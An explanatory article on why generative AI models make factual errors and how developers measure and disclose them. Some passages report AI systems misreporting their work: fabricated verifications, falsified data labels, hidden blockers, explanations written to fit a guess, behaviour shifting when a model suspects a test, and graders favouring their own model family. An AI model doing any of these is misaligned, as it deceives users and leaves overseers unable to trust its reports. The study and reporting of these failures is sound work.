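# Who checks what generative AI writes: developers' documentation and users' duties

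## What generative AI gets wrong and who is in a position to catch it

Generative AI models produce text, images or other material in response to a request. Those that write text are called large language models, and the best-known services that run on them are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to look up facts, summarise documents, draft legal and medical writing, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the output is false, and a false sentence usually has the same grammar, tone and level of detail as a true one.

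A statement in an AI output is a factual error if the best available evidence contradicts it, regardless of intent. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, applies the same test to misinformation of every origin, and argues that a language model's errors cannot be lies because it has no beliefs or aims. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, but definitions vary. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the research, also count statements that go beyond the evidence supplied, some of which may be true. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the word for confident errors and treat a suitably hedged wrong answer as only a hypothesis. Many of the troublesome cases contain fabricated details, which are specific invented items such as a name, date, figure, quotation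 or citation.

### Why a false sentence reads like a true one

Developers, the organisations that train models, work in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text and its internal settings shift until it predicts the next word well. The text isn't labelled true or false. A large model seldom gets spelling and grammar wrong because they follow patterns that recur everywhere, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language article from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives the example of pet photographs, which a program can learn to sort into cats and dogs but no program could learn to sort by the pet's birthday.

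Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind that article, turn the intuition into a proof. They compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a test set that is half valid statements and half random false ones, and use the model itself as the judge, counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Then:

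error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The term δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never appeared in training, the error rate in judging whether a date is right is close to one half, and the lower bound on the error rate in writing approaches one. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

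A related theorem uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in training to estimate how many never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely miss them. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well, because they also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network may be a worse store for titles than a database.

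Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors that survive to scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, or declining to answer because the model does not know. A model asked for a birthday therefore does better on average by guessing, which has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, than by abstaining. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models from 2025. On one set of factual questions, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini by right answers, 24% to 22%, but it got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on the rest.

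As a remedy, they propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) if it answers, which is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. At t = 0, the usual arrangement, a mistake loses nothing, so guessing always beats abstaining. Choosing t is hard because the right threshold depends on what somebody will do with the answer. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, as the *Nature* version points out, but a wrong capacity limit for a lift could do a great deal.

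Even with better scoring, reducing errors would mean losing some correct answers. Yona and colleagues argue that models may be unable to separate their right answers from their wrong ones. A model that is right on 75% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence is well calibrated, but its confidence does not show which quarter are wrong. In a simulation with confidence scores of typical quality, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Developers are often unwilling to lose that many. The same tradeoff appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known limitations). On factual questions without search tools, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more right answers and more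 wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about whether errors are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only calculations and a fixed list of questions, and responded "I don't know" to everything else. They are correct, but few people would want to use such a program.

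Human preferences may add to the pressure. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for a similar effect in invented citations by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in those with pretraining alone, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. The models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Naboulsi does not claim to have shown that rewards are the cause, since instruction-following alone could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, users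 who ask for sources as a precaution can prompt a model to invent them.

### Kinds of error

Errors differ in where the evidence against them lies, and that largely decides who could find it.

A wrong fact conflicts with the public record. Alansari and Luqman give the example of an answer that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, an error anyone can find by checking an atlas.

An invented source is a reference to a work that does not exist. Naboulsi observes that it is just as convincing as a real one to anyone who does not look it up. Garbled references are harder to classify. Naboulsi treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the intended work, and as fabrication if the reference identifies a different one.

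A real source may also fail to support the claim attached to it. Shao describes a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, which places a generated summary in search results, cited as fact an April Fool's piece about microscopic bees powering computers. The source existed, so to catch the error someone had to read the piece and recognize it as a joke.

When a model misreads a document the user supplied, the user already has the text needed to catch the error. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model is given a sentence saying that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, and its answer is that plastic pollution disrupts recycling in cities. Checking an answer against one sentence is easy, but checking a summary is harder for someone who asked for it to avoid reading two hundred pages.

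The last kind is a false report of the model's own work. Models now carry out long tasks with software tools and finish with an account of what they did. Anthropic screens training runs for final reports that contradict the model's actions, and found clear-cut cases in 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on one set of tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists examples that Anthropic disclosed for an earlier model, which reported that it was looking after pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) when it was not, and fabricated a verification. Readers can't check such claims in a library, because the evidence is in logs and files that they may never see.

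### One paragraph, claim by claim

Several of these errors can sit together in a few lines. Every particular in the following passage is invented.

> In March 1987 the hydrologist Marta Ellingsen found that 38% of the wells in Halversted held more nitrate than the law allowed. "We have been drinking our own fertiliser," she told the town council. (M. Ellingsen, "Nitrate in shallow wells", *Journal of Rural Hydrology* 12, 1987, pp. 41–58.)

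The passage reads as one short story with a reference. Verification means checking a statement against evidence from outside the output, so anyone verifying the passage has to split it into at least six claims.

| Part | Claim | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A hydrologist called Marta Ellingsen did this work | An employer's records, or a survey report under her name |
| Date | The finding dates from March 1987 | The dated survey report or the council's papers |
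| Figure | 38% of the wells exceeded the legal limit | The survey's measurements, and the limit in force at the time |
| Quotation | She spoke these words to the council | Minutes, a recording or a newspaper report of the meeting |
| Citation | The article exists at that place in that journal | The journal's table of contents |
| Support | The article reports the 38% | The text of the article |

Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others. Ellingsen could be real and the quotation invented, or the article could exist but give a figure of 18%. Finding the article in a catalogue therefore doesn't confirm the number.

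Showing that a source exists is also easier than showing that it does not, because one hit confirms an article, while a failed search may only mean that the catalogue has a gap. To create some questions about works that certainly did not exist, Naboulsi compared each candidate title with four databases, discarded partial matches, and then checked for existing titles with a similar meaning.

The wording of the passage doesn't help a reader judge whether it is true. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn", so an exact date like "March 1987" is no evidence that anybody found anything that month.

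### What the developer, the deployer and the user each know

The developer (the "provider" in EU law) knows the test results. It also controls the training and scoring, and through them how readily the model abstains. However, it does not know the particular case in which someone uses the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the simulated scenarios in its behavioural audit do not mirror real deployments, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests do not represent average use. These warnings concern behaviour and safety rather than factual accuracy, but a factual test can differ from a user's own questions in the same way. Even if a test represented real use perfectly and showed that one answer in ten was false, the developer would not know which answers were false.

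The deployer is an organisation, such as a law firm, a hospital or an airline with a customer chatbot, that uses a model in its own work or builds it into a service for others. It knows who will read the output, for what purpose, and which documents the model can draw on. It can add a search tool, keep logs, or have an employee review answers before they go out. Sometimes it also holds the evidence that settles whether an answer is correct. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, a case Shao cites, the airline could have checked the answer against its own fare rules.

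The user reads an output and decides whether to rely on it. The user may also be the only one who knows how it will be used, for example that a date is going into a court filing. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* tells users to treat the service as a first draft and to verify quotations, data and references. But users have little control over the errors themselves. Shao notes that vague requests can make errors more likely, but the system produces the specific falsehood. Yona and colleagues add that outputs become harder for users to verify as they grow more sophisticated.

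One organisation or person can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is the developer of its models and the deployer of ChatGPT, and a lawyer who practises alone is both deployer and user.

One way to combine this scattered knowledge is for users to tell the model how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues tested something similar in February 2026, giving four leading models of the time factual questions with the scoring rule attached. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty for a mistake rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without an added consistency check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold for answering in ordinary requests.

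Developers publish their test results and tell users to verify what matters. Can users do this if they know how serious an error would be but not how likely it is? If not, how much of the checking should fall to the deployer and the developer, who can learn more about how likely errors are but often know less about their consequences?

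## How developers measure factual errors

Developers use two main kinds of test to estimate how often a model makes factual errors. In a closed-book test, the model answers short factual questions without a search tool or documents. In a conversation test, it replies to the kinds of requests people send to chatbots, and a grader checks the whole reply for false statements. Closed-book tests are easier to grade and repeat, while conversation tests are closer to what users do. Users cannot apply the error rate from either test directly to the next answer they get, because the rate depends heavily on which questions the test includes and on what the developer divides the number of errors by.

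### Closed-book tests

In 2024, OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Each question needed one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. For most questions, at least one of OpenAI's models at the time also had to give a false answer. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the answer key on 5.6%. About half of those disagreements came from faults in the questions, so OpenAI estimated that roughly 3% of the set was flawed. Differences between models that score above 97% would therefore mean little. Because OpenAI chose questions that were hard for models, the scores do not estimate how often a model errs on everyday questions.

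The grader is usually another language model. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One SimpleQA question is about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct however the model phrases it. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, although it contains the right name. "I don't know" is an abstention, and so is advice to look it up online. (Some tests add a category for partly right answers, which the formulas below leave out.)

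Call the number of correct answers c, the number of incorrect answers i and the number of abstentions a. Three measures are in common use:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + i + a)

net score = (c − i) ÷ (c + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answered falsely instead of abstaining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

Suppose two invented models each answer the same 100 questions.

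| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 25 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Net score | 45 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 83% | 17% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 26% | 20% |

Model A does better on accuracy and net score, but its hallucination rate is five times that of model B, so an advertisement could truthfully present either as the more reliable. The last row matters most to a user who already has an answer and wonders whether it is false. The two models are fairly close on that measure, which a reader could not tell from the hallucination rates alone.

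Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues corresponds to a threshold of 50%, meaning that answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses k points instead, model A scores 70 − 25k and model B scores 40 − 10k, so they tie at k = 2. Someone for whom a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer model B, even though it gives far fewer right answers. That probably applies to much medical and legal work.

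On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini were only two points apart on accuracy, but o4-mini had a net score of −51 and a hallucination rate of 99%, compared with −4 and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

#### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience, based on the net score. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm has published only a tenth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. The test's main result is an index that runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many answers wrong as right scores zero. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8.

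Models with the same index score can have different hallucination rates. A model that scores 50 could have answered 75% of questions correctly and 25% incorrectly, or answered 50% correctly and abstained on the rest. Its hallucination rate would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second. To tell where a model falls between these cases, a reader also needs at least its percentage of correct answers, wrong answers or abstentions.

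A change in the net score can be informative even without the counts of right and wrong answers. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score on closed-book questions. Its wrong answers must therefore have increased slightly more than its right ones. The drop is small and so only weak evidence, but it suggests that answering more often helped users very little on this kind of question.

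Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a real counterpart to model A. On the same set of answers, it ranked first on the AA-Omniscience index and 15th on non-hallucination, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. It got enough questions right to outweigh its errors, but on questions it could not answer correctly, it abstained less often than fourteen other models. A weak model can score very well on non-hallucination by declining nearly every question, and one that declined them all would get a perfect score.

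Developers have used the term "hallucination rate" for different fractions, so older figures need particular care. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The earlier o1 had 47% and 16%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones. The reported rates appear to be shares of all questions, which would mean the 33% is not comparable with a current AA-Omniscience figure. If the remaining questions were abstentions, the formula above would give 80% for o3 and 30% for o1.

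### Tests on realistic conversations

People usually ask chatbots for explanations, plans and drafts rather than single facts, and a reply may contain dozens of claims that no answer key covers.

To measure factual errors in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI started with ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. It removed identifying details, had the new model reply to the same conversations, and measured whether each reply contained any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. In the previous section's invented passage about the wells of Halversted, for example, a user might have flagged the date. If a new model gave the right date but made up the hydrologist's remark to the council, its reply would count as containing a factual error but not as repeating the flagged one.

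OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The gains were largest at settings where the model answers quickly with little reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates on this test to be much higher than in ordinary use because the test consists of conversations especially prone to hallucination.

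The choice of conversations can also bias comparisons between models. Two models might each make factual errors in 20 of every 100 conversations, with one model's errors unrelated to the other's. If a developer tests both only on conversations in which the older model failed, and that model repeats its mistakes, it will fail every time, while the newer one will fail about a fifth of the time. The newer model will look five times better even though the two are equally accurate. The real bias would be smaller, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and related models share weaknesses. It would affect the comparison between Astra and Sol only if Sol was among the "prior models" whose users flagged the conversations. OpenAI recognises the same effect elsewhere in the card, where it says that earlier models are expected to score lower on prompts written to get round their refusals.

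Users also flag only the errors they notice, so such a test is more likely to include a wrong capital city than an invented page number that nobody looked up. Counting any error in the reply partly corrects this, since the grader examines claims that the user may have passed over. But a conversation in which the user noticed none of the errors never enters the collection.

#### Errors per claim and errors per reply

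The error rate in a conversation test can depend heavily on whether claims or replies are counted. Aigazine gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, from late 2025, on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figures were 1.5% and 8.8%. The newer model's error rate was therefore lower by nearly half for claims and by about a third for replies.

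The gap between the two measures grows as replies get longer. At the 0.8% rate, if errors were independent, a reply with n claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.992ⁿ. That is about 5% for a paragraph with six claims and 38% for a memo with sixty. In practice errors tend to cluster, because one mistake about the subject leads to several others, so the true figure for the memo is probably lower. Even so, a reader who needs a whole document to be right can take little reassurance from being told that 99% of a model's claims are correct.

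Longer answers can score higher on other tests. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, checks each reply against a list of criteria, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore adjusts scores for length. On the version for clinicians, a reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Counting the replies that contain any error favors shorter replies instead, and a developer could improve that count just by making the model write less.

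Reported error rates also change when the developer changes the test. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies contained a major error. In the later comparison with GPT-5.2, the rate for GPT-5 Thinking was 7.3%. The prompts, the grader or the version of the model may have changed. The difference is nearly as large as the improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, so it is only safe to compare models tested together on the same test.

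Some developers publish relative figures for factual errors. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts in medicine, law and finance. Such figures are useful for deciding whether to upgrade, but they help little in deciding whether to check an answer, because a 37.3% fall could take the error rate from 40% to about 25% or from 4% to about 2.5%.

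Larger tests also give more precise results. If a model's true error rate were 30%, a test with 100 conversations would typically give a result within about nine points of it, and one with 1,000 conversations within about three. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who criticised OpenAI for giving "barely any details about the evaluation" of hallucinations in Astra and for omitting the number of test items.

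OpenAI has long used complaints from users. For GPT-4, in 2023, it collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual and used them in training. The GPT-4 system card reported that the model did 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding errors about the world at large, and 29 points better at avoiding errors about a text supplied with the request. If the training data and the test both come from the same source of user complaints, a good result may partly reflect training on similar cases. Users with similar questions would still benefit, though others would perhaps benefit less.

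### When a model does the grading

Paying people to check every claim in thousands of long replies would be too expensive, so developers use AI graders for conversation tests too. This task is much harder than checking whether a reply matches a known short answer, such as "Wout Weghorst". OpenAI described its method in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. A model with web access picks out the factual claims in a reply, looks for evidence on each one, and sorts the errors into major and minor.

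To test the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This may well be right, since people, unlike models, get tired when they check many claims in a row. But it means that OpenAI had the final say on the accuracy of its own grader, and 75% agreement is low for measuring error rates of a few per cent.

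As models improve, the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the measured error rate. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, a grader that catches 8 of them and wrongly rejects 1% of the 990 true claims will report about 18 errors, more than half of which are its own mistakes. If a better model makes only 5 false claims in 1,000, and the same grader catches 4 of them and again rejects about 10 true ones, it will report about 14 errors. The number of false claims has halved, but the reported rate has fallen by only 22%. A grader may also accept a false claim because it learned the same falsehood in training, so the error is never counted. Web access helps only if the pages the grader finds are accurate.

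Graders may also be biased toward certain models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gives better grades to Claude models than Mythos 5 did. Such bias matters little for questions with one-word answers, and more when the grader has to decide whether an error is major. If the same grader is used throughout, a constant bias distorts comparisons between a developer's own models less than comparisons with a competitor's model.

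### What search tools change

Closed-book tests leave out search to isolate what the model has stored and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. But many users have search switched on, which greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA right without search, while a version built for search got 90%. Part of this gain may come from the search tool finding the answer key, since SimpleQA is public.

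Closed-book results still matter for a model with a search tool, because the model has to select when to use it. If it does not detect that it is guessing, nothing prompts it to look anything up. Readiness to abstain in a closed-book test is therefore some evidence, though indirect, that the model will search when it needs to.

Search also changes the kinds of errors a model makes. The model can easily find an obscure date, but it can now misread a page, cite a source that does not support its claim, or repeat a joke as fact, as Google's AI Overview did with the microscopic bees. SimpleQA would miss most of these errors because it grades only the final answer and does not check the cited page. A conversation test can catch them if the grader compares claims with their sources. The search tool also occasionally fails, and the user then needs to know that no search took place.

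### False reports about the model's own work

Models that edit files, run programs and search the web can also misstate what they did. Developers can check these statements more easily than claims about the world because they have a log of the model's actions. A grader can compare the model's final message with the log and look for contradictions.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen because they were likely to elicit dishonest reports. It counted final messages that misled the user about completed actions, access to tools, verification or work supposedly continuing in the background. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misleading messages was four times Astra's. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally require a web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention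 that the tool was unavailable. Sol's failure rate on this test was ten times Astra's.

These are large improvements, but a ratio doesn't show how often false reports still occur, since a tenfold drop could end at 5% or at 0.1%. OpenAI also ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products, so users of those products may see fewer false reports than occurred in the tests. A company that builds on the model with its own instructions might not get that benefit.

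To study ordinary requests rather than tests designed to elicit failures, OpenAI also took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn, had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the responses of the software tools. A monitoring model then checked for misconduct and graded its severity from 0 to 4. It flagged misconduct at severity 1 or 2, where overclaimed success and overstated confidence usually fall, on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Those figures include other misconduct, such as working around restrictions, so the rate of false reports alone must be lower.

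The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

A model may report more carefully when it suspects it is being tested, which is a serious problem for every test of honesty. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Apollo declined to draw strong conclusions from Astra's low rate of falsification, because Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in about half the samples across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning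 setting, and Apollo had only three days for the work. Test awareness is less of a problem for closed-book tests, since a model that suspects a test still cannot recall a birthday it never learned, though it might abstain more or less often than usual.

Anthropic likewise screens training runs for false reports by comparing each report with a record. Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed work less often than Mythos 5 did, and it less often makes up inputs it was never given. But Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows a deployer's instructions to assert something it recognizes as false when it judges the harm to be low. A net score would not capture any of these changes, because it measures errors on questions where the model is under no pressure to answer falsely.

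A model can also behave well but be less reliable on facts. Claude Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its safety filters, in Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. However, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucinations than Fable 5. Deployers could reasonably choose different models for legal research and unattended coding.

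Progress on false reports has not been steady. In September, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a test named Blocker Deception alongside the broken-search and user-flagged tests. A blocker is an obstacle that stops a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also includes this test. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline doesn't name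 the comparison model. It seems most likely to be GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the fourfold improvement that OpenAI measured in September may have been lost by November.

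## What system cards tell a user and what they leave out

To decide what to check, a user needs to know which kinds of statement a model tends to get wrong, and roughly how often. The system card is the obvious place to look, and a product page such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers readers to it for detailed safety results. Recent cards contain some warnings that a user can act on, but hardly any error rates that apply to ordinary use.

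### Warnings a user can act on

Anthropic put two such warnings in the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. The model hallucinates slightly more than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. It also confidently stated answers it was unsure about in what Anthropic calls "a surprising number of cases".

Anthropic found these overconfident answers when it reviewed about 1.5 million training episodes. AI tools summarised the episodes, Claude models read about 400 of them in full, and a person examined the notable claims. In one episode, the model was given a picture puzzle about folding a cube. In its private reasoning, it picked option B because B seemed to be the usual answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, though it had never done that analysis. In another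 episode, the model settled on a score of 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then reported 0.82 without explanation.

Most of the overconfident answers involved mathematics, and most of the unexplained changes were to numbers the model had estimated or read off a figure. A user can therefore redo the calculation or reread the chart even when the explanation looks sound, because the model may have written it to fit a guess.

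It is much harder to tell how often this happens, because training episodes are not users' requests and Anthropic gives no count. Anthropic also monitored internal use of the model and found seriously misleading accounts of a calculation in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In its example, the model calculated a company's working capital as $3,300, found that this was not among the multiple-choice options, and chose $3,600, leaving out the breakdown that would have exposed the mismatch. The training review suggests that the fault is fairly common, while the monitoring suggests that it is very rare. The two cover different tasks and degrees of severity, and a user cannot tell which is closer to their own case.

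On the public questions of AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 answered 17 more questions in every hundred, on balance 11 correctly and 6 incorrectly, so more than a third of the additional answers were false. People who move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 will get answers where they used to get "I don't know", and they should trust these answers least. But nothing in an answer shows that the older model would have declined to give it.

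Anthropic also reports that when a user insists on something the model has the information to reject, Opus 5 gives in more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but less often than the other recent Claude models. If the model agrees only after a user keeps arguing, its agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the user is right.

### The reviewer's objection

Before publishing the card, Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with internal discussions and records. Mythos 5's review described the section as honest and often self-critical but raised two main objections. The draft did not mention that Opus 5, when it directs other AI agents, can pass their claims on to the user without verifying them. It also understated Anthropic's measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them.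 In traffic from the pilot, in which staff and outside users tried the model before release, measurements suggested that these retractions were more frequent than usual.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, and the published review records that revisions followed. The company also plans to develop new measures of overconfidence. But its account of the pilot still contains no figures. Internal testers complained of overconfident and unsupported claims, sometimes based on data the model had made up, "often followed by theatrical retractions". External testers reported much the same. Anthropic adds that not all of this feedback matches the trends it found when it tried to measure such behaviour more precisely. Publishing those measurements would help users, because anyone who leaves after the first answer won't see a later retraction.

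The objection comes from Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic trained and prompted, so it is not an independent audit. But Mythos 5 had access to internal channels closed to outside readers, and Anthropic chose to publish the criticism.

The table of contents lists a test called "overconfidence", on which Opus 5 gets a nearly perfect score. The test covers only one situation, in which someone asks the model for a command for an unfamiliar software tool and the model should read the documentation before running anything. A model can do well on this test and still bluff about a cube puzzle, but the test's name could easily leave a reader with the opposite impression from the summary.

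Anthropic can also look for signs of fabrication that users never see. It used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into short descriptions for transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. It repeatedly found that when the model invented facts, its internal activity represented them as fabrications. The transcripts were a selected sample, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, so this may not hold for most errors. If it did, a developer could perhaps warn the user about a particular sentence, which would be far more useful than an average rate.

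### A hallucination rate that changed twice in about a day

OpenAI opens its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra with a seven-point overview of what matters most about the launch's safety. None of the points concerns factual errors, which are covered in a short section of their own with a chart of results from the test on user-flagged conversations. OpenAI cautions that error rates in ordinary use should be much lower, but doesn't say by how much. A rate of 20% on the test could correspond to 5% in ordinary use, or to 0.5%.

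OpenAI did publish specific figures in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. A table there lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 12.2%. The table gives no scores for other developers' models on this test, and no footnote explains whether it is the same as the user-flagged test or whether the percentages count claims or replies. According to a general note, scores are the maximum at any effort setting, which for an error rate presumably means the lowest. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its programming interface, and it says ChatGPT's output may differ slightly.

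The number also changed. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the post. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then withdrew it for reasons it said were unrelated to the figures.

| Time of copy | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
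| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| By the evening of 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first version and 4.7 times in the second. Someone who read the post on the first evening would have seen a much more flattering comparison than someone who read it a day later.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. This is a reasonable account of benchmark scores in general. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates, because the details of a test are often still changing in the last days before a launch. Some of the other revisions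 made competitors look better, including higher scores for two Claude models on a health test.

A shift of two percentage points makes little difference to an accuracy score of 80%, but it could double an error rate of 2% or bring it to zero. OpenAI itself describes noise of a few percentage points, so a reader should hesitate to treat 2% and 4.2% as different results.

Knowing how many items the test had would help show whether chance could explain the change. With 200 items, 4.2% would be about eight errors and 2% would be four, and two runs could easily differ by that much. With 5,000, the counts would be 210 and 100, and something about the test or the model must have changed. The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy criticised OpenAI for leaving this number out of the card. Sol's rate moved in the same direction at the same times, which suggests a change in the test or the grading rather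 than luck, but OpenAI has not said what changed.

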